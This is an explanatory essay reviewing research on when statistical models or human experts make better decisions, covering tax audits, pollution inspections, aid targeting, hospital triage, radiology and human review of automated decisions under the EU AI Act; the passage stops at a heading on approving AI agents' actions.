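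It is harder to establish why inspectors skipped audits. Brockmeyer reported that the firms' recorded characteristics did not explain it. Inspectors may have neglected work that someone else had chosen for them. They may also have had good reason to skip an audit because they knew something that wasn't on file, such as that the firm had stopped trading.

In another part of the experiment, the researchers gave inspectors a summary of the main risks and the detailed third-party data for a random selection of desk audits, regardless of how the audits had been chosen. This made inspectors more likely to start the audit, so some of their reluctance probably came from the work of finding out what was wrong with a case. But it did not significantly increase what they found, so not knowing the reasons for the score doesn't seem to explain the lower yield.

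The results also depended on the available records. The score's cases were more likely than the inspectors' cases to uncover evasion among firms with third-party data, but less likely among other firms. If the only problem had been that inspectors put less effort into the score's cases, those cases should have done worse in both groups. This is fairly good evidence that the score did worse among the other firms because it had too little data on them, although an audit that starts with a clear mismatch in customs records may also need less effort to succeed.

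The randomly chosen desk audits can separate the two explanations more cleanly. Inspectors chose neither those firms nor the score's, so a difference between these groups would mostly reflect how well the score selects. A difference between the random cases and the inspectors' own would still reflect both how well inspectors select and how much effort they put into cases they chose. To separate the two further, a future trial could give each inspector an unlabelled list that mixes the score's choices with a colleague's.

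The distinction matters less to a tax authority deciding whether to adopt this particular score, because it would have to rely on the same inspectors and their reluctance would be a drawback of the change. It matters more to anyone who wants to know whether the inspectors had private information, because the 47% gap alone isn't enough to establish that.

Bachas and colleagues estimate that even a more sophisticated formula, built with machine learning, would have raised detected evasion only moderately. They point to the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data. Such a model has to be trained on past audits, and in Senegal inspectors had selected nearly all of those. The training data would therefore include few of the kinds of firm that inspectors rarely audited, which is again the problem of selective labels.

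Italian tax records gave a model more data. In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues used the tax returns and audits of all the country's sole proprietors, with a method designed to account for people having chosen the past audits. They estimate that replacing the least promising 10% of audits with ones chosen by their model would raise detected evasion by as much as 38%. Because the other 90% of audits would stay the same, the estimate shows that the tax office chose some audits poorly, but it doesn't show that a model should choose all of them.

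### Pollution inspections in Gujarat

In Gujarat, officials decided which industrial plants to inspect for pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) worked with the state regulator to double the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants, regardless of how much anyone thought they polluted. The extra visits were meant to bring those plants up to the official minimum inspection rate.

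The plants improved their compliance only slightly. In the study's 2014 version, Duflo and colleagues report that the regulator was more than twice as likely to inspect these plants and to cite them for breaking pollution standards, but no more likely to find extreme polluters, defined as plants with emissions at five times the regulatory limit. Most of the extra citations were evidently for lesser breaches.

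Extra random inspections achieved little in the experiment, but that result alone doesn't measure the value of the inspections officials chose. Officials were already visiting some plants many times and had dealt with the easiest targets first, so even a carefully chosen extra visit might have achieved little. The researchers also couldn't just compare plants that officials inspected often with plants they seldom inspected. Officials went most often to the plants they expected to be dirtiest, so that comparison might make inspections appear to cause pollution.

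To get around this, Duflo and colleagues modeled how the regulator and the plants respond to each other. They coded each of the regulator's documents as an action by one side or the other, such as an inspection or a plant's response to it. The 2014 version used about 10,000 such interactions to estimate how much regulation cost different plants. The experiment added inspections unrelated to officials' suspicions, which the ordinary records lacked. After fitting the model to both the records and the experimental data, the researchers could simulate what the same number of inspections would achieve if plants were chosen differently.

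Duflo and colleagues estimate that the regulator's chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as random ones would have. The regulator concentrated its visits on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, which might receive ten a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. Enforcing the official minimum everywhere without more staff would probably have made pollution worse, because it would have taken inspectors away from the dirtiest plants. An outsider who saw only the number of inspections could mistake this targeting for neglect.

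But the comparison is with chance, not with a risk score. Duflo and colleagues also find that the regulator had poor information about how much plants polluted. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 plants are extreme polluters, officials have time to visit 100 plants once each, and only visits to extreme polluters reduce pollution.

| How the 100 plants are chosen | Extreme polluters visited |
| --- | --- |
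| At random | 10 |
| By officials | 30 |
| With perfect information | 100 |

The officials do three times as well as chance, although 70 of their 100 visits achieve nothing. A score that found 40 of the polluters would do better. In Gujarat, a score would have needed reliable emissions readings, which were scarce. Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Such readings would help officials choose plants, but they would also make a good formula possible, so the case for discretion could weaken even as officials got better at using it.

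### Cash aid in Indonesian villages

Most people would recognise what the tax inspectors and the regulator were looking for once they found it, but poverty is less clear-cut. A welfare agency in a rich country can check an applicant's income, but in poorer countries most potential recipients work informally and have no reliable record of their earnings. Many agencies there therefore use a proxy means test, a formula that predicts a household's consumption from its assets.

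*Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) compared this formula with the judgement of neighbours in 640 Indonesian villages. In some villages, the formula decided who received aid. In others, villagers ranked every household from richest to poorest. A third group combined the two methods. The researchers then compared the results with households' actual consumption, counting a household as poor if it consumed less than two dollars a day per person, adjusted for local prices.

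By that standard, the formula made the fewest errors. The villagers' ranking and the combined method were both somewhat worse at identifying the poor, though not by enough to make a significant difference to poverty in a typical programme. Adding the villagers' judgement to the formula made the results worse, so the two were not complementary here.

Villagers seem to have been using an idea of poverty that differed from low consumption per person. In the 2010 version of their study, Alatas and colleagues report that the villagers' lists agreed more closely with how individual villagers ranked one another, and with how people rated their own position, than with consumption per person. They also found that the results were not explained by powerful families steering aid to their relatives, which is the obvious worry about local choice.

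Suppose two households each consume $1.90 a day per person. One has a healthy adult son who has been out of work for a month, and the other is headed by a widow with no relatives nearby. A formula that predicted consumption perfectly would rank them equally. Their neighbours might well put the widow first, and the son's family might agree. If so, the formula doesn't measure what the villagers mean by poverty.

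The agreement with individual rankings is not conclusive, because neighbours who share a prejudice will express it both in a meeting and in private. The agreement with people's views of their own position is more persuasive, because a family whom the village unfairly disliked would have no obvious reason to rate itself as well off. The evidence shows that villagers had a consistent idea of poverty, but it does not show that this idea was the right basis for giving out public money.

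Villagers were also more satisfied with the lists and the process when the community made the selection. This could be because the lists matched their own idea of poverty, as the researchers suggest, or because people like to have a say. For an agency that needs local consent, this greater satisfaction might justify a few more errors by the agency's own standard, particularly if they have little effect on overall poverty.

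### The poorest households or those who gain most

Both the formula and the villagers were meant to identify people in need. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) asked whether need should be the only criterion, using data from a charity's cash transfers in Kenya. They separately predicted how deprived each household was and how much a transfer would help it.

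The 2022 version describes the method, a machine learning technique called a generalised random forest, which uses many decision trees to estimate how the effect of a transfer varies between households with different characteristics. This requires data on households that received money and comparable households that didn't.

The households that gained most weren't reliably the poorest, so the charity faced a choice between the two aims. A common way of weighing them is to count a gain for more when it goes to someone who has less:

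value = gain ÷ consumptionᵖ

The exponent p measures how strongly the agency favours the poor. When p is zero, the agency considers only the size of the gain. In this invented example, Grace consumes $1 a day and would gain 10 cents from a transfer, while Peter consumes $2 a day and would gain 30 cents.

| p | Value of helping Grace | Value of helping Peter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 |
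| 2 | 10 | 7.5 |

Grace comes first only if p is above about 1.6. When p is 1.6, a small gain to her counts about three times as much as the same gain to Peter, who has twice as much to live on. Haushofer and colleagues conclude that choosing households by deprivation alone was unattractive in Kenya unless the agency had an extremely strong preference for redistribution.

This study shows that a statistical rule can target aid by expected benefit when the data are good enough. It compared such rules only with one another, so it doesn't show that officials or neighbours can tell who would gain. The quality of the rule can also matter a lot, as the 2022 version warns that an agency using simpler prediction models could have reached a different conclusion about whom to help. The study also complicates the verdict on the Indonesian villagers, whose lists researchers had graded by consumption.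 A list that does worse on consumption could do better or worse on benefit, depending on why the villagers departed from a ranking by consumption.

### Restaurant inspections in Boston

In *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2019) compared three ways of choosing which Boston restaurants to inspect for hygiene: the inspectors' own judgement, a "data-poor" formula that just averaged the number of violations found at a restaurant's past inspections, and a "data-rich" model made up of many decision trees.

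In the published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), both formulas predicted violations substantially better than the inspectors did. Even the simple average did well, which suggests that the kind of data matters more than the amount. The city wanted to predict violations, and it had records of earlier violations at the same restaurants. Senegal's tax authority had customs data for some firms but few past audit results, and Gujarat's regulator knew little about most plants' emissions.

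Better predictions did not lead to better decisions in Boston, because inspectors often overrode the recommendations. They did so partly to serve the department's other aims, which might have justified the overrides, but Kim and colleagues found that the overrides did not substantially improve results overall. Inspectors in Senegal also resisted a formula's choices, but their own choices turned out better than the formula's.

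An agency can divide its decisions between a statistical score and its staff. In Senegal, the score did better for firms with third-party data and inspectors did better for the rest, so the tax authority might use each to choose audits among the firms where it did better. The calculation below uses invented success rates and assumes that 28% of audits are of firms with third-party data.

| Who chooses the firms | Audits that find evasion, with third-party data | Audits that find evasion, without it | Overall |
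| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The score | 60% | 30% | 38% |
| Inspectors | 50% | 45% | 46% |
| The score where there are data, inspectors elsewhere | 60% | 45% | 49% |

With these figures, inspectors do better than the score overall when fewer than 60% of audits have third-party data. Above 60%, the score does better, even if the inspectors are as skilled as before. The share of Senegalese taxpayers with such data was rising during the study, as the authority digitised its records and required firms to file details of their transactions electronically. A comparison made in 2018 may therefore be a poor guide to whether inspectors or the score should select audits several years later.

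Poor records strengthen the case for discretion only if officials know what the records leave out. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026), another study from Senegal, compared officials with algorithms at valuing property for taxation and found that the officials did worse. The researchers attribute this to the officials' limited knowledge, not to collusion with owners. A property's value depends largely on things that anyone can record, such as its size and location, whereas a tax inspector may learn about a firm over years of dealing with it. Taxpayers who owed the same amount did not mind whether an algorithm had made the decision, so, unlike in the Indonesian villages, the gain in accuracy came without a loss of public approval.

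## Emergency doctors and radiologists: dividing cases between person and model

Senegal's tax authority could have used the score to choose audits where it had good data and left the rest to inspectors. Hospitals have a similar choice with individual patients. A doctor can review and adjust a model's answer in every case, or the hospital can assign some cases to the model and the others to a doctor. Which works better depends on what information doctors have that the model lacks, and on how well they combine the model's answer with their own view.

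### Too many tests and too few

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2023) trained a model to predict which emergency patients were having a heart attack, then compared its predictions with doctors' decisions about whom to test. Doctors tested some patients with a low predicted risk, who did not benefit. They also failed to test some patients with a high predicted risk, and some of these patients went on to have serious heart problems or die.

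An untested patient has no test result, so this is another case of selective labels. Mullainathan and Obermeyer dealt with it partly by using later health records, because an untreated heart attack usually has visible consequences. But a bad outcome doesn't prove that the doctor was wrong to skip the test, since the patient may have been too frail for any treatment that might follow.

They therefore also compared shifts that tested more patients with shifts that tested fewer. Suppose one shift tests 40% of high-risk patients and another tests 20%. If patients reach the shifts as if at random, fewer deaths among the first shift's patients would show that the extra tests helped. The comparison confirmed both the over-testing and the under-testing.

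Doctors who are paid for each test, or who fear lawsuits, might test too many people, but that wouldn't explain why they miss the patients at highest risk. Mullainathan and Obermeyer blame errors of judgement. They have suggestive evidence that doctors use too simple a picture of risk and give too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain. If so, simply telling doctors to order fewer tests would reduce waste but might leave even more high-risk patients untested.

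### Pairs of patients with the same record

Doctors may still know things that a model doesn't, even if they make predictable mistakes. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test for this and applied it to doctors' decisions about whether to admit emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. A standard tool, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, uses nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin, to give each patient a score from 0 to 23. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. A doctor can also ask whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse, but the score doesn't include this.

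The test pairs patients whose recorded facts are the same or nearly the same. Any formula that uses only those facts must treat identical patients alike. If doctors admit one patient in a pair and discharge the other, and the admitted patient is usually the one who turns out to be in danger, the doctors must be using information beyond those facts.

In the following invented example with ten pairs, an error means admitting a patient who didn't need it or discharging one who did.

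| Number of pairs | Doctor's decisions | Outcomes | Effect of swapping the two decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Same for both patients | Same or different | None |
| 1 | Different | Same for both patients | None |
| 5 | Different | Only the admitted patient was in danger | Two more errors |
| 1 | Different | Only the discharged patient was in danger | Two fewer errors |

Only the last six pairs provide evidence. If the doctor had no extra information, swapping the decisions within a pair would be as likely to remove errors as to add them. We can therefore toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap, and compare the possible results with the doctor's actual decisions. The six pairs have 64 equally likely combinations of swaps. One has fewer errors than the doctor made, and six have the same number. Alur and colleagues break ties at random, so on average half of those six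 count against the doctor. The chance of doing this well by luck is therefore (1 + 3)/64, or about 6%, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

The real data covered 3,617 patients at three hospitals from 2014 to 2018. A patient counted as needing admission if they had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and were readmitted within 30 days. With 100 pairs, Alur and colleagues happened to get a five-to-one split, as in the example. With 1,000 pairs, all identical on the nine facts, they found 44 in which the two patients differed in both decision and outcome, and in 42 of those the admitted patient had the bad outcome. Randomly swapping the decisions within pairs almost never matched the outcomes as well.

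This is strong evidence that the doctors used something beyond the nine facts as the score records them. That need not have been intuition, because the score groups measurements such as haemoglobin into bands, and the doctor may have seen different readings for two "identical" patients. Alur and colleagues got similar results when they defined the facts in other ways. If the missing fact is often the use of blood thinners, the hospital could add a question about them to the form.

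The doctor's decision may also affect the recorded outcome. A patient on a ward can have an urgent procedure that she would have managed without at home, and the procedure then counts as proof that she needed to be admitted. At these hospitals, a specialist usually decided on the procedure, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the specialist mostly sees patients the emergency doctor has admitted. This could explain the whole result only if, among discharged patients who would have had a bad outcome on a ward, more than nine in ten got through the next month without dying or being readmitted. That seems unlikely, though the effect could account for some of the 42 pairs.

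A later paper, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), compared patients with the same total score. This is an easier test for doctors to pass, because patients can reach the same total in different ways. The doctors' decisions still predicted outcomes at most values of the score, including those just above and below the usual cut-off for admission. A doctor's opinion is most likely to be useful near the cut-off, where the score gives little reason to choose one decision over the other.

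### Less accurate, but still informative

The same doctors made more errors than a simple cut-off on the score would have.

| Who gets admitted | Share of all patients admitted | Correct decisions | Share of patients with a bad outcome who were admitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Those the doctors chose | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Everyone who scores above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% |
| Everyone who scores above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
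| Everyone who scores above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

Most of the score's advantage comes from admitting fewer people. Only about 42% of patients had a bad outcome, so a rule that sends more people home is, up to a point, correct more often. To match the doctors' admission rate of 86%, the hospital could admit everyone who scores above 1 and a random three-quarters of those who score exactly 1. At that rate, about 55% of its decisions would be correct, the same as for the doctors.

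A doctor who clearly predicts less accurately than a score can still add information. Alur and colleagues imagine an expert who sees two useful facts, only one of which is in the records, but weighs both crudely. A formula that weighs the recorded fact well can predict more accurately than she does, even though it lacks the other fact.

Suppose a score puts 100 patients in a high-risk group, 80 of whom are in danger, and 100 in a low-risk group, 20 of whom are in danger. Admitting the high-risk group and discharging the low-risk group is right for 80% of patients. A doctor who ignores the score would admit 70% of the patients in danger and 30% of the others in each group, so she is right for 70% of patients.

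| | In danger among those she would admit | In danger among those she would discharge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk group | 56 of 62 (90%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |
| Low-risk group | 14 of 38 (37%) | 6 of 62 (10%) |

Her opinion is informative in both groups, and with enough patients she would pass the paired test. But if both kinds of error are equally serious, the hospital should admit anyone who is more likely than not to be in danger. Regardless of her opinion, that means admitting the whole high-risk group and discharging the whole low-risk group.

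If sending home a patient in danger is three times as bad as a needless admission, the hospital should admit anyone whose chance of being in danger is above 25%. The doctor's opinion then matters only in the low-risk group.

| Who decides | Sent home in danger | Admitted needlessly | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The score | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| The doctor | 30 | 30 | 120 |
| The score for the high-risk group, the doctor for the low-risk group | 6 | 44 | 62 |

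Dividing the patients costs least, although it leads to more errors than using the score alone (50 compared with 40). A doctor who passes the paired test can contribute, but the hospital still has to work out for which patients her opinion should change the decision.

### Radiologists who saw a model's prediction

A hospital could also show the doctor the model's answer and trust her to combine it with what she knows, rather than dividing patients between them. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) with 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologists saw only the X-ray or also saw a model's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The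 model, published in 2019, used only the X-ray and gave a probability for each of several conditions. The main analysis covers two of them: a cloudy area in the lung, and an abnormality of the heart or the centre of the chest.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest radiologists to assess every case and took their average view as the correct answer. This avoids selective labels, because every case has an answer. But a model that correctly detected something all five radiologists had missed would count as wrong. The findings held under other definitions of the correct answer, including one that kept only the clear-cut cases.

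The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they could see its predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the model's, but on average they became no more accurate and took about 4% longer. The clinical history, however, reduced the average gap between their estimates and the correct answer by 4%. The history is private information only in the sense that nobody had given it to the model. Hospitals have it on file, but privacy law and the work of preparing it make it hard to use for training.

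Gains and losses cancel out in the average. The predictions improved radiologists' assessments when the model gave a condition a very low probability, and worsened them when the probability was intermediate. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but worsened the assessments of those who were already confident, and usually right, that nothing was wrong.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this equation to the radiologists' estimates:

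log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the model's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

The strength of the model's evidence is how many times more likely the model is to give that prediction when the condition is present than when it is absent. Ideally, b and d both equal 1, and the radiologist measures this strength after allowing for what she has already seen on the X-ray. The estimated weights were 0.26 for the model's evidence (b) and 0.88 for the radiologists' own (d), so radiologists relied much too little on the model's evidence compared with their own. They also treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same image.

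Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The model then gives a probability of 40%. Taken alone, that prediction is six times as likely for a patient with the condition as for one without it. But the model is reacting to the same shadow. Suppose that among patients with such a shadow, a prediction of 40% is equally common whether or not they have the condition. The radiologist has then learned nothing from the prediction and should stay at 20%. If she treats it as independent evidence and gives it full weight, she goes up to 60%. With the estimated weights, she goes up to about 32%.

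In this example, underweighting the model limits the damage from counting the shadow twice. A radiologist who only underweights the model would move part of the way towards the right answer, so seeing the prediction would never make her worse off, but double counting can move her in the wrong direction. If Agarwal and colleagues are right about both mistakes, telling radiologists to trust the model more could worsen their assessments in such cases unless they also learn to allow for the overlap.

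The researchers grouped the radiologists' assessments by how double counting would affect each assessment, and measured how each group changed when the radiologist saw the prediction. The error is the gap between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' answer, and it averaged about 22 percentage points.

| Effect of treating the prediction as independent evidence | Share of assessments | Change in error |
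| --- | --- | --- |
| Right direction, not too far | 25% | 9.5 points lower |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52% | 3.2 points higher |
| Wrong direction | 23% | 4.2 points higher |

Weighted by their shares, these changes add up to almost zero, which matches the overall result. The sorting depends on a statistical estimate of how a radiologist should have responded, but the experiment shows directly that uncertain predictions did harm. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would not, on average, do worse when given more of it.

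In the Colorado trial, teams did better when they saw the child protection score, possibly because it summarised records they had little time to read. The radiologists' model assessed an image they had to look at anyway.

### Sending each case to one or the other

Since seeing the prediction helped in some cases and hurt in others, a hospital could use the model to decide who handles each case. Computer scientists call this learned deferral. The system estimates from past cases how well the model and the person are likely to do, and passes a case to the person when the expected improvement is worth the person's time. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best such rule for their radiologists, with three options: the model alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the prediction. For each case, the rule picks the option with the lowest value of

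m × V(s) + C

where s is the model's prediction, V(s) is that option's expected loss from wrong decisions on cases with that prediction, and C is the cost of the radiologist's time. V counts a missed condition as 1, and m converts it into dollars. Judging by the radiologists' own recommendations, a false alarm was about half as bad as a missed condition. C is $10 for a radiologist, with or without the prediction, and zero for the model.

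The table uses invented values of V for two kinds of case.

| Model's prediction | Model alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with the prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 40% | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

When the prediction is 3%, the model is better and cheaper, so it should decide. Seeing the prediction helps the radiologist, but she still does worse than the model alone. When the prediction is 40%, the radiologist alone does best. She reduces the loss by 0.08, which is worth $10 only if missing the condition costs more than $125. Showing her the prediction would make her decision worse at the same cost.

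The real cases followed much the same pattern. For cloudy areas in the lung, the best rule left almost every case to the model if a missed condition cost less than $100. When that cost was high enough, radiologists took part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the model's prediction. The most accurate division of cases reduced the loss from wrong decisions and saved $4.90 per case in radiologists' time, compared with having radiologists read every case alone.

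If the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, the best rule would have shown them the prediction in every case they read, and it would have assigned many more cases to a radiologist with the prediction. Separating people and models is therefore a remedy for particular mistakes, which training might reduce. The radiologists also differed a good deal, and 48% of them became more accurate with the predictions.

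The rule uses the average performance of all the radiologists, although about a fifth of them were more accurate than the model. A hospital that knew who they were should send them more cases. The rule also covers only one condition at a time. If a radiologist has to read the X-ray anyway to look for something else, leaving the lung finding to the model saves little time.

People may also behave differently once the rule is in place. A radiologist who knows that the model keeps the easy cases may expect every case she receives to be difficult. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on how such systems can change people's expectations, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, by Agarwal, Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky.

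Learned deferral would also require hospitals to let a model decide some cases alone. Knowable Magazine reports that about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration as of early 2026 were for radiology. But Agarwal and colleagues point out that approved tools for clinical decisions typically support a doctor, and this arrangement brought no average gain in their experiment.

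### Letting a formula combine the two views

Another option is to ask the radiologist for an opinion before she sees the model's prediction, then combine the two with a formula. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the best combination would rank a random patient with a condition above one without it 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the model alone.

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) proposes a way to use a doctor's judgement only where it improves the prediction. The method groups patients so that, within each group, no formula a hospital might realistically use predicts the outcome much better than the group's average. It then uses past cases to fit a straight line in each group that predicts the outcome from the doctor's judgement. If her judgement is unrelated to the outcome in a group, the line is flat and her judgement doesn't affect the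 predictions for that group.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah prove that, in each group, this reduces the average squared error of the predictions by at least

4 × (covariance of the doctor's judgement and the outcome)²

compared with any of those formulas, apart from a small allowance for whatever the formulas can still predict within the group. In the low-risk group of the earlier example, the covariance is 0.064, so the guaranteed reduction is about 0.016. The actual reduction is slightly larger, from 0.160 to 0.143. The doctor's opinion improves the predicted probabilities even if the hospital weighs both kinds of error equally and so wouldn't change any decision.

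They tested the method on X-rays of patients who might have a partly or fully collapsed lung. The radiologists were no better than the models on average, but their judgement could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients, and the method could identify those patients in advance. A hospital could therefore ask a radiologist about those patients and leave the rest to the model. For the patients with internal bleeding, Alur, Laine and colleagues reduced more than 5,000 combinations of characteristics to seven groups in the later paper, which makes it practical to write a rule for when to ask the doctor.

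Such a formula relies on doctors continuing to report what they really think. Agarwal and colleagues warn that radiologists might report strategically if a computer combined their estimates with its own. For example, a radiologist who thinks the chance of a condition is 60%, and expects the formula to pull her estimate down, might report 90% to make sure the patient gets a follow-up. The formula would have learned its weights from radiologists who had no reason to exaggerate, so it would give her report too much weight.

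## People who review automated decisions and actions

The radiologists in these experiments formed their own view of each X-ray. Many people now instead review what a system has already decided or is about to do, and have to approve, override or escalate it. An official might have to sign off a long list of automated decisions. A programmer using an AI agent, a system that can act by running commands or sending messages, might have to approve each command before it runs. Most of the items are sound, so the reviewer is looking for a few bad ones among many.

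### What the law asks of reviewers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, in order to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, monitor it, notice when it malfunctions, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. INNOQ's *Article 14*, a plain-language summary, adds that they must be able to intervene and override the system.

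These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems used in fields such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028.

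Reviewers who are aware of automation bias can still give in to it. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on AI providers, and so does too little about how design and context cause over-reliance. For example, a provider that puts a warning on the screen still can't control how many cases an agency gives each reviewer.

Ben Green raised a more basic objection in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). Such policies depend on people being able to tell when an algorithm is wrong and correct it, and Green argued that people generally can't. Requiring a human reviewer may then do harm, because an agency can point to the reviewer instead of fixing the system. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, summarise Green as showing that oversight requirements have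 repeatedly helped to legitimise systems whose underlying problems nobody had addressed.

Some reviewers do seem able to tell when to depart from an algorithm's recommendation. The Pittsburgh screeners were more likely to reject miscalculated risk scores than correct ones. Lee and colleagues also cite a randomised trial of a student advising programme at Georgia State University, whose researchers estimated that advisers had plausibly used facts outside the algorithm to target about two-thirds of their interventions. Neither finding shows that overrides improved results overall, but they suggest that the skill depends on the setting, particularly on whether the reviewer has information that the system lacks.

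### Does adding a person improve the decision?

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The table gives the average differences, measured in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Average difference | 95% interval |
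| --- | --- | --- |
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for tasks such as writing or drawing | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

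AI helped people, but on average a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. An agency considering adding a reviewer to an automated system would usually otherwise let the system act alone. If the system is already more accurate than the reviewer, the relevant figure is the loss in the last row.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, at least one of the two would be right about 88% of the time on the reviews and 95% on the birds. Both tasks therefore left room for improvement, but people knew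 when to trust themselves only with the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, plausibly but without testing it, that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when the AI is wrong.

The average may be slightly too pessimistic, because the better of two measured scores is often better partly by luck. Results also varied widely between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the tasks may not reflect how people use AI outside the laboratory. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no clear difference on average.

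The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers behind the pooled results. In the typical study, participants judged about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included a condition with this feedback.

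When participants got feedback, the person and the AI together did 0.12 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone, compared with 0.17 worse when they got none. The gap was larger when the AI also explained its answers (0.30 better with feedback, 0.31 worse without), perhaps because people need to see outcomes before they can tell a good explanation from a bad one. Berger and colleagues call this evidence tentative. Only 24 results combined feedback with explanations, and none of the studies randomised feedback, so those with feedback may have used tasks that suited people better.

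### Reviewers who miss the worst errors, and reviewers who ignore the score

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) looked at what reviewers change. Its 292 participants, mostly students at ETH Zurich, predicted how 20 American high school students had ranked in a national maths test. For each student, they saw nine facts and a recommended prediction from either a statistical model or another person. The two sources gave nearly identical numbers, and participants knew that both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. A randomly chosen 108 participants had to submit the recommendation unchanged, and the other 184 could adjust it.

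Those who could adjust the recommendations did so 63% of the time and made their predictions slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4. They were less likely to change the worst quarter of recommendations, which were at least 26 percentiles off, than the rest (60% compared with 64%). When they did change one of the worst, they moved it less (by 9.6 percentiles, compared with 11.3).

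Participants in the experiment saw only the facts that the model had already used. A very large error often means that a student did much better or worse than those facts would suggest, and a reviewer usually can't tell this from the same facts. Even an ideal reviewer might therefore have missed most of the large errors. The experiment shows that people make changes even when they have nothing to add, and that these changes do harm. It can't show how reviewers would do if they had information that the model lacked.

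It also supports Green's worry about false reassurance. Participants who could adjust the recommendation made less accurate predictions than those who couldn't, but rated their confidence in them higher, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41. The option to adjust also made participants more likely to choose the model over the other person's advice, which they did 73% of the time, compared with 66% without the option.

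Reviewers can also pay too little attention to a system, and the college admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues may be an example. They worked with a selective American university that received 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 cycle. Officers saw a score from 1 to 10 next to each application, based on the predicted chance of admission. The researchers had built two models of similar accuracy from slightly different past data, and chose at random which model's score the officers saw. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants, so many people's scores depended on an arbitrary technical choice. Officers saw only one model's score and no measure of this uncertainty.

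Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4% of those whose higher score was shown to officers and 4.0% of those whose lower score was shown. The difference of 0.4 percentage points has a standard error of 0.3, so it could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of score had little effect on the officers' decisions. But the data are also consistent with an effect of about one percentage point, which would raise an applicant's chance of admission by roughly a quarter because the university admits so few.

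The result suggests that experienced staff don't simply pass on whatever number they are given, but it doesn't show that these officers were correcting the models' errors. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the officers may have given the score real weight but discounted small differences, or may have hardly used it. The university had presented the score as a rough guide to where they should direct their attention, not as a recommendation. Officers who had to approve or reject a recommended decision might have followed it more closely.

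### How often people approve an AI agent's actions

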